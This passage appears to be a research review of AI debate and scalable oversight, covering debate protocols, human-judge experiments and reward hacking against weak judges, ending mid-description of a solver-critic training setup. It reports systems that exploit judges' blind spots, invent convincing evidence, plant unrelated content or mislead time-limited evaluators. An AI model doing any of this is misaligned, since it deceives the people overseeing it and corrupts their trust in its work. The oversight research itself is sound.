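Irving and colleagues compared forms of supervision by the problems each can settle in principle. A judge who checks a single system's solution can settle any problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. If an opponent may object, the system may reply, and so on, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer could solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

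Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked to count the prime numbers below about a billion. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After 30 rounds a single number remains. The judge tests whether it is prime and otherwise only adds and subtracts.

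In the 2018 version, the judge reads the whole debate and works out who won. But Alice can also write out the computation that determines the winner, and Bob can point to a faulty step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge whose reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length but not its content. Such a judge can therefore settle every problem that a judge who reads the entire debate can.

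Their paper puts the minimum a judge must read at around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. The number of bits proven to be enough depends on how much work the original judge had to do. If that work takes as many gates as the cube of the input length, the judge needs to read only 63 bits.

### Bits are not minutes

Most work that needs oversight involves steps that are harder to check than an AND gate, which anyone can check at a glance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a favorable example from code review. One system submits a large change, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The two systems narrow the dispute to a call to a software library, and finally to which version of that library is running in production. A person can look that up without understanding the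 change.

Another dispute might come down to whether a statistical assumption was justified. Naming the disputed step would take just as few bits, but settling it could take an expert a day. Debate theory limits how many things the judge must look at, but not how long each one takes. A day is still a large saving if checking the whole work would take years, but a judge with only 30 seconds couldn't settle the dispute.

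People also disagree with one another and change their own answers from day to day. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, allows for this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the rules. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that the answer to a question is yes. Bob can stop the debate at any estimate he thinks is wrong, and the judge then collects independent human answers to that question and compares them with Alice's estimate.

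The number of answers the judge needs grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small errors in individual judgments affect the final result, but not with the length of the computation. For K = 1, the protocol's formula requires roughly 20 million answers. The constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires, but a fixed number of human judgments can still be too large to be practical.

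The judge must also tolerate small discrepancies, of up to about 1/600 when K = 1. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can use this slack to plant unrelated information in the debate and still win. So even when the verdict is correct, the judge may have read arguments that the winner selected for another purpose.

### When nobody can find the flaw

When Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much the judge must read, they assume the debaters have unlimited ability. This assumption hardly matters for the billion-gate computation, because Bob can rerun it and compare the results. It matters when an argument is too large to write out, and Alice instead states only the main claims and supplies details on request.

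*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates that Barnes and Christiano ran between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Debaters on the wrong side could produce long, complicated chains of argument that their opponents had no short way to rebut, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

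Suppose, for example, that a very large number is the product of two primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number has factors, and they know that it does, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that this is false but doesn't know which range contains a factor. If he guesses, she splits that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim. After ten rounds of guessing, the chance that he has followed a particular factor through every split is one in ten billion.

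The judge has no good rule for this situation. If Bob loses whenever he can't locate the flaw, Alice can win with false arguments. If Bob can win just by insisting that a flaw exists somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the complete argument. In code review, this would mean documentation so detailed that it answers every plausible objection. An honest debater then needs no special ability to win, but the debaters lose the advantage of discussing only a small part of the argument.

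### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice gains if the next round shows an error in the direction she predicted, and loses if it shows an error in the opposite direction.

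Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob honestly reports his uncertainty by giving each a 90% chance of being true. That is enough to stop Alice from profiting on average by betting that one of them deserves a higher estimate, because she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time.

However, a dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against an honest Alice. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true, the conclusion needs every one of them, and Bob falsely insists that one is wrong. He again gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice knows they are all true, but each estimate is off by only 0.1, so she earns little by exposing any one error. If Bob does the same at the next level, the errors shrink to 0.01.

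To prevent this, the argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition. An argument that needs ten subclaims to all be true has ρ = 10, and every further necessary step makes it less stable.

Accumulated evidence is better in this respect because ρ can stay constant as more is added. Suppose that 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works and the majority decides. Overturning the result requires 20 of the 80 to be wrong. If those 20 are a random selection, each of the 80 has a one in four chance of being among them, so ρ = 4. With 1,200 studies split in the same proportion, ρ is still 4.

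An honest Bob can defeat false claims even when the argument for them is unstable. Only an honest Alice needs the stability condition, so where it fails, the judge rejects some true claims but does not start accepting false ones. That error is better than the reverse when the judge is deciding whether to let an AI system do something dangerous. But the condition excludes much careful reasoning, including ordinary mathematical proofs, in which one bad step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such steps to a computer proof checker.

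The method has other drawbacks. The proven limit on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per level, and at ten subclaims this factor alone is about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on the strategy Alice has chosen.

### Picking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limits on the guarantee with a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob works out ρ, how sensitive her argument is to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise the debate continues from a subclaim Bob picks at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he never needs to know which subclaim is false.

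Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a modeling assumption, and a majority is enough to establish it. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random will find an error at least a quarter of the time. The table compares this with more fragile arguments, assuming that Alice makes as few errors as possible and that every claim splits into subclaims in the same way for three levels.

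| Alice's argument | ρ | Chance that one debate catches a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims are true; majority decides | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims are true; majority decides | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

In the first case, about 270 debates would catch a false claim with 99% probability. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so at two minutes per judgment they would take nine hours of human time. That is far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree, but still much more than cross-examination, which requires only a few bits.

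In the new procedure, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can need substantially fewer human judgments if it treats them as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. For d levels, the number needed is roughly ρ^d. Doing better would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgment, which they doubt is possible.

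Their result also explains why cross-examination reduces the judge's work. In a record of a billion gates, one wrong gate can change the output, and a judge who doesn't know where to look would have to check a large share of them. Bob can spare the judge that work by naming the wrong gate in 30 bits, but he can't name it when the argument is obfuscated.

### Judges who make predictable mistakes

These procedures let human judgment settle the last disputed point. If a judge makes random mistakes in 1% of such decisions, repeating the debate will usually correct them. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose a judge always gets one kind of step wrong, and one step in a million is of that kind. A billion-step record then contains about a thousand such steps. A dishonest Alice can put her error in any one of those steps, and a dishonest Bob can point to a correct step that the judge will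 call faulty.

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general point that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's "cognitive blind spots". A paper he wrote with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata calls this judge hacking in its title. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sketches a change to the debate procedure that would partly protect against it.

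Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few wrong verdicts from a judge can lead to a large error in what a system learns in training. They also find cases where debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

Some evidence suggests that debaters can exploit human biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to dominate later evidence. These tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at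 least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. A system that trained against human judges for a long time might have a much larger one.

### Juries

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They take relatively little work in a debate, because each juror has to examine only the disputed point. If seven jurors make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, because most people share a misconception, the majority is right 29% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

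Combining votes seems to help human judges somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about science or technology before and after reading a debate. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. People who judged alone reached 58%. The samples were small, and letting groups discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy further.

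AI jurors would save human time, but their errors are often strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between the errors of jurors running the same model at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging seven jurors reduces error about as much as averaging 1.04 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either. Jurors also tend to err by accepting wrong answers, which accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small models in *SLMJury* (2026).

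Discussion can worsen jurors' judgments when they are all the same model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* found that in three-member panels of this kind, jurors who alone held the correct view abandoned it 26% of the time, while jurors who alone held the wrong view corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models and assigned them different personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. The experiment changed models and personas together, so it's unclear which made the jurors more willing to learn from a correct minority.

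## Debate experiments with human judges

In theory, a debate judge needs to look at only one disputed point. In experiments, human judges have instead read the whole exchange, usually several hundred words, and then chosen between two answers.

Debate experiments need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. Researchers also need to know the right answers so they can score the judge. Many have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them old science fiction. On its hard questions, most people who had 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer, while people who read it without a time limit chose the right one. Experimenters usually keep two answers per question, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. They create an information gap by limiting the judge's time with the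 story or hiding the story altogether.

### Ninety seconds with the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, half of which were wrong. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong.

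The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could always read and search the full story. In some rounds they also saw the snippets, and in others both the snippets and the arguments. Snippets improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The ranking was the same on the other questions.

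A slightly longer time limit would probably not have changed this. In pilot rounds with a smaller group of judges, it made almost no difference whether the limit was 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and in the main study most judges answered before time ran out. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments take more than half a minute to read, so many judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a survey afterward, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who did not.

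Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a written rebuttal to each argument, which the previous study had not included. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences could be due to chance. Poor rebuttals do not seem to be why the judges did no better, since at least 85% of the rebuttals in a sample directly addressed the argument they were supposed to answer.

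### Hiding the story

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University hid the whole story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were students on the university's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge could ask questions. Judges had no time limit, but they competed for a score that fell slightly with each extra round, which gave them a reason to stop once they were learning little.

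The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The adviser could write twice as much per round as a debater, so judges had as much to read as in a debate. Michael and colleagues see consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also evaluates a single system that may be misleading them.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story. However, the consultancies began four months after the debates did, and the group of participants changed over that time, so some of the difference may have another cause.

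Judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Judges lost points for taking time and lost many more for confident mistakes. Debates averaged −0.89, only slightly better than the −1 a judge would have scored by stopping immediately and calling the question 50-50. Consultancies averaged −1.24.

A third of the wrong verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their minds, before anyone had answered the argument that persuaded them. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In about half of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the passage that would have settled the question.

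Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used, and it was bad at lying. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the system wrote 16 versions and chose the one it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and had at most 900 words, and a tool again verified the quotes. The 21 judges, selected from a group of 30, had weeks of practice. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The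 project took more than 1,000 hours, including practice, for 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes each.

Judges in these debates were equally accurate whether they could comment and ask questions after every round or only read a finished transcript. This is useful for a busy overseer, who can read a transcript without taking part in the debate. Judges' confidence was also informative. Those who read transcripts were at least 75% sure of their answer on 65% of questions, and on those questions they were right 94% of the time.

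Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only where debaters can show the judge verifiable evidence. Without the quote tool, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have found out.

### Judges with opinions

Overseers often have views about the work they review, unlike people judging a debate about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited reference sources, and the judge could question the debaters. A session took about 11 minutes.

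Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancies fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. For judges with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For skeptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the harm in consultancies came from advisers who talked judges out of correct answers. When a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge still held it at the end only 49% of the time.

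### The 2026 experiments

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues collected one judgment from each of 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. One question, about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, asked participants to choose between a true statement, that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market, and a false one, that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded the idea was not viable. People who think nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement. Roughly half of the participants held a mistaken general belief of this kind.

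The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which wrote three turns of up to 100 words. There was no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotes. Participants were told not to look anything up and had to decide which side was right from the arguments alone.

In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterward. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In the consultancy experiment, where people listened to one adviser, 16 of 80 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than in the debate experiment, where it rose from 58 to 68.

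Much of the improvement after debate came from people whose general belief was mistaken. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still worse than a coin flip, while the others' accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of these debates. Carro and colleagues ran two more experiments in which people read a debate and judged it alone before joining a group discussion. In those experiments, debate raised accuracy by 11 and 4 points. Across all three experiments, accuracy among 324 people rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. In the main experiment, final accuracy was only nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, and with groups this small, that gap could be chance, so the before-and-after change is better evidence that debate helped.

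In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that what they learned carried over, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

#### What voting added

After participants had judged the debates alone, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate, and combined their individual answers. With equal votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, so weighting produced only two more correct verdicts out of 72 after the debate.

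Most of the rise in accuracy came from reading the debate, since voting did not help before it. After the debate, individuals in the pooled debate and discussion experiments were right 61.3% of the time. Weighted voting added about four points and equal voting about one, which are small gains for three times as much human reading.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept. When judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold. An overseer could accept those verdicts and look more closely at the rest, but a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

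#### Mixed results with AI judges

When AI models judged the same debates, the results depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models showed no significant change. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates and could still be confused by them.

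The small models also strongly favored whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer 83% of the time when the correct argument was first and 42% when it was second. Anyone using such a model as a judge would need to run every debate in both orders.

To imitate people with prior opinions, the researchers told models to hold a true or a false belief about each subject. Debate then raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. But when GPT-5.2 was told to hold the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6%. Rahman and colleagues got better results with a similar method, in which they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. It judged debates correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

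The panels of identical AI jurors may be evidence against debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because lone correct jurors gave in more often than lone mistaken ones. In seven-member panels, jurors in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In three-member panels, the correct jurors had even been slightly more confident than the mistaken ones. Requiring a panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%, partly because panels that never agreed counted as wrong.

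This evidence is weak, however. The difference in three-member panels could be chance, and it reversed in mixed panels. The models may also have followed instructions to believe something false more consistently than instructions to believe something true. The jurors talked among themselves, with no trained opponent assigned to expose the error. Among the people in the main experiment, debate changed almost five times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

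### Comparing the studies

The meaning of "no debate" in the table varies by study. In Parrish and colleagues' study, judges had the story and snippets but no arguments. In Khan and colleagues' study, they had only the question and its two answers. In the last two studies, "no debate" refers to the judge's own answer before the debate. Gains are in percentage points.

| Study | Time or length | Evidence available to the judge | Who debated | Gain over no debate | Gain over consultancy |
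|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Full story and snippets | Hired writers | −1.6 | Not tested |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | Full story and snippets | Hired writers | −2.6 | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | No clock; a small penalty per round | Verified quotes | Mostly student debaters | Not tested | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues | No clock; a small penalty per round | Verified quotes | GPT-4 | Not tested | −2 |
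| Khan and colleagues | Up to 900 words | Verified quotes | GPT-4 Turbo | +28 | +10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 11 minutes | Arguments that cited sources | GPT-4o | +6.9 | +10.1 |
| Carro and colleagues, main experiment | Up to 600 words | Arguments only | Claude Opus 4.5 | +16.3 | +8.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in every study except the one where the adviser was GPT-4, a poor liar. But consultancy is easy to beat when its adviser is wrong half the time, as it was in these studies. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human advisers deceived judges in 40% of cases, which implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. At those rates, consultancy would match debate if the adviser were right about 86% of the time. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it had the story,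 so an overseer who simply believed it would have done better than the human judges did with its debates. Debate is worth using when the overseer has reason to fear that the agent is arguing for a wrong answer.

#### Quoted evidence

Differences in the evidence available to judges are probably the main reason some experiments failed and others succeeded. In both studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges without arguments still had the debaters' chosen snippets and could search the story. These experiments therefore measured what arguments add to evidence the judge already has, and found that they added nothing. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the people who scored 60% had no evidence at all, so the 28-point gain includes everything judges learned from the quotes.

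Perhaps those judges would have done almost as well with the quotes alone. None of these studies tested this by hiding the story and showing some judges only the debaters' chosen quotes. The comparison would be valuable for a part-time overseer because quotes take less time to read than a debate. But debaters may choose their quotes more honestly when they know an opponent can reply.

The 2026 experiments show that arguments can help even without verified evidence. Accuracy after debate was 58%, compared with 84% to 88% in the studies with hidden stories, but the questions, judges and debaters also differed. No study with human judges has removed verified quotes from a debate while keeping everything else the same.

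#### Rebuttal, questions and skill

The two-turn study showed that a rebuttal is not enough by itself. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better because debaters always had to expect another round of criticism and because judges could ask questions. Khan and colleagues tested the second explanation and found that questions made no difference. None of these studies tested the first by comparing debates with and without rebuttals while the story was hidden.

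Debater skill may matter, but there is little evidence from human judges. Human judges were right 84% of the time with student debaters and 78% with GPT-4 debaters, a difference that could be due to chance. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. They did not repeat this comparison with human judges. Their human judges were also unusually well prepared, and no study has compared trained and untrained judges on the same debates.

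#### Time

Judging time does not seem to fully explain when debate helps. The successful debates with hidden stories took longer to judge than the 90-second ones, and the early stopping that Michael and colleagues observed suggests that haste causes some errors. But debate did not help judges who had five minutes and could search the story, while debates of at most 600 words, about two and a half minutes of reading, helped people in 2026.

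None of these studies varied the judge's time in a setting where debate was known to work. The pilot limits of 60 to 120 seconds can't show how time pressure changes debate's benefit, because arguments did not help in that setting even when judges had five minutes. It is therefore unknown how much of that benefit an overseer with 30 seconds would get.

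## Training AI systems against a judge weaker than they are

A wrong verdict in a debate experiment affected only one question, but a judge's mistake in training can affect every later answer, because the system learns to produce more of whatever the judge approves. A system is reward hacking when it raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

A hypothetical system is right half the time when it answers honestly. The judge approves 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so an honest answer earns an average reward of 0.575. One answer in a thousand uses a trick, such as citing an invented authority. The judge always approves these answers, although only 10% of them are right. Someone who tested the judge on the system's current work would find the judge right 87% of the time and might never notice the trick.

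If each round of training reproduces each kind of answer in proportion to its reward, the odds of the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.575, or about 1.74, every round.

| Rounds of training | Answers using the trick | Average reward | Answers that are right | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.58 | 50% | 87% |
| 13 | 57% | 0.82 | 27% | 43% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.99 | 11% | 11% |

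The judge's accuracy falls sharply, even though the judge has not changed, because training has shifted the system's answers toward ones the judge gets wrong. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. Real training algorithms differ in detail, but they also make well-rewarded answers more common.

According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), training can reinforce a pattern only if the system sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Some AI judges have marked answers correct that contained only an opening brace, or only a statement that the answer is correct. Testing the judge alone reveals such flaws, but not which ones a particular system will trigger.

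Random errors do less damage than systematic ones because they favor no particular kind of answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. In reward hacking, training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge rejects right answers in a regular pattern, the trained system also generalizes from that pattern. Combining several judges into a jury does not remove the pattern if they all share it.

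Developers can detect reward hacking by having a stronger judge grade a sample of the answers that the weaker judge grades, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps. Leniency alone cannot explain why the weaker judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, because a lenient judge would overrate all answers by the same amount.

### People with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to test systematically whether RLHF makes a system better at fooling people who have limited time. They trained one small model to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program,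 and could write and run their own tests.

People judged only the results, and automatic substitutes for them supplied the reward during training. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories, and another imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

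Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but people approved more of the model's work. The false positive rates below cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
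| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These numbers come from a training setup with serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The code also cut the story given to the model in training so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

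They then corrected the setup with the general reward model by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Something besides the missing text therefore contributed to the original result, but they did not test whether it was the older model or the lack of reasoning.

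Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific setting, where the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. That setting had the same basic fault. They accept that training on human approval gives a system an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

People with three minutes and the full story still approved more wrong answers from the trained model, and they did not try less hard. They used the whole three minutes before and after training, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The experiment therefore still shows what can happen when a judge rewards plausibility without access to the evidence. A part-time overseer who reads only an agent's summary is in a similar position. But the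 agent in the experiment usually lacked the evidence too, so it could not have earned its reward by being right. An agent that has the evidence may win approval more easily through honest work, as the corrected run suggests.

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, it invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for the wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, and evaluators who could not follow it relied on their own tests instead. In one example, a program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The setup may explain part of this. It limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which Chandna and colleagues think may have encouraged dense code, and it cut off roughly a third of the problem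 descriptions.

#### The effect on approved work

Suppose an agent's work is correct 70% of the time and a reviewer approves 95% of the correct items. With a false positive rate of 41.0%, the reviewer approves 66.5 correct and 12.3 wrong items out of every hundred, so 15.6% of the approved work is wrong. With a false positive rate of 65.1%, the reviewer approves 19.5 wrong items, and 22.7% of the approved work is wrong.

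The overseer would see the approval rate climb from 79% to 86%, which looks like progress, although the agent has not improved. Checking a few approved items by hand would not help much if the checker is as easy to fool as the reviewer. Detecting the problem takes a checker with more time, or a source of truth that does not depend on the agent's argument.

### Replacing the human judge with an AI

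In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that people cannot judge long tasks fast enough for training, since a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. They expect each generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next, while humans write the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure.

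This saves human time, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty judges, concludes that AI judges err mostly by accepting work they should reject. That makes them poorly suited to the job. One weak judge graded answers to science questions against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. It wrongly accepted 19.8% of the items that should have failed and wrongly rejected 4.4% of those that should have passed. In training against a weak medical judge, the share of newly accepted criteria that the judge had wrongly counted as met rose from 39% to 65%. Training against a strong judge showed no such trend.

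A stronger judge solves only part of the problem, because the rubric may leave things out. A system can meet every listed criterion while its answers become less accurate or more long-winded. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best result with a strong judge came from a system trained on science questions, but judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred that system to its untrained version only 37.6% of the time.

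Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that an AI system trained strongly enough will find and exploit flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. They suggest using a second AI system that has a reason to point out the flaws.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same title, tested this at Google DeepMind with competition mathematics. The problems have known answers, which the researchers used to measure the results but withheld from the debate training. Each round works as follows:

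1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
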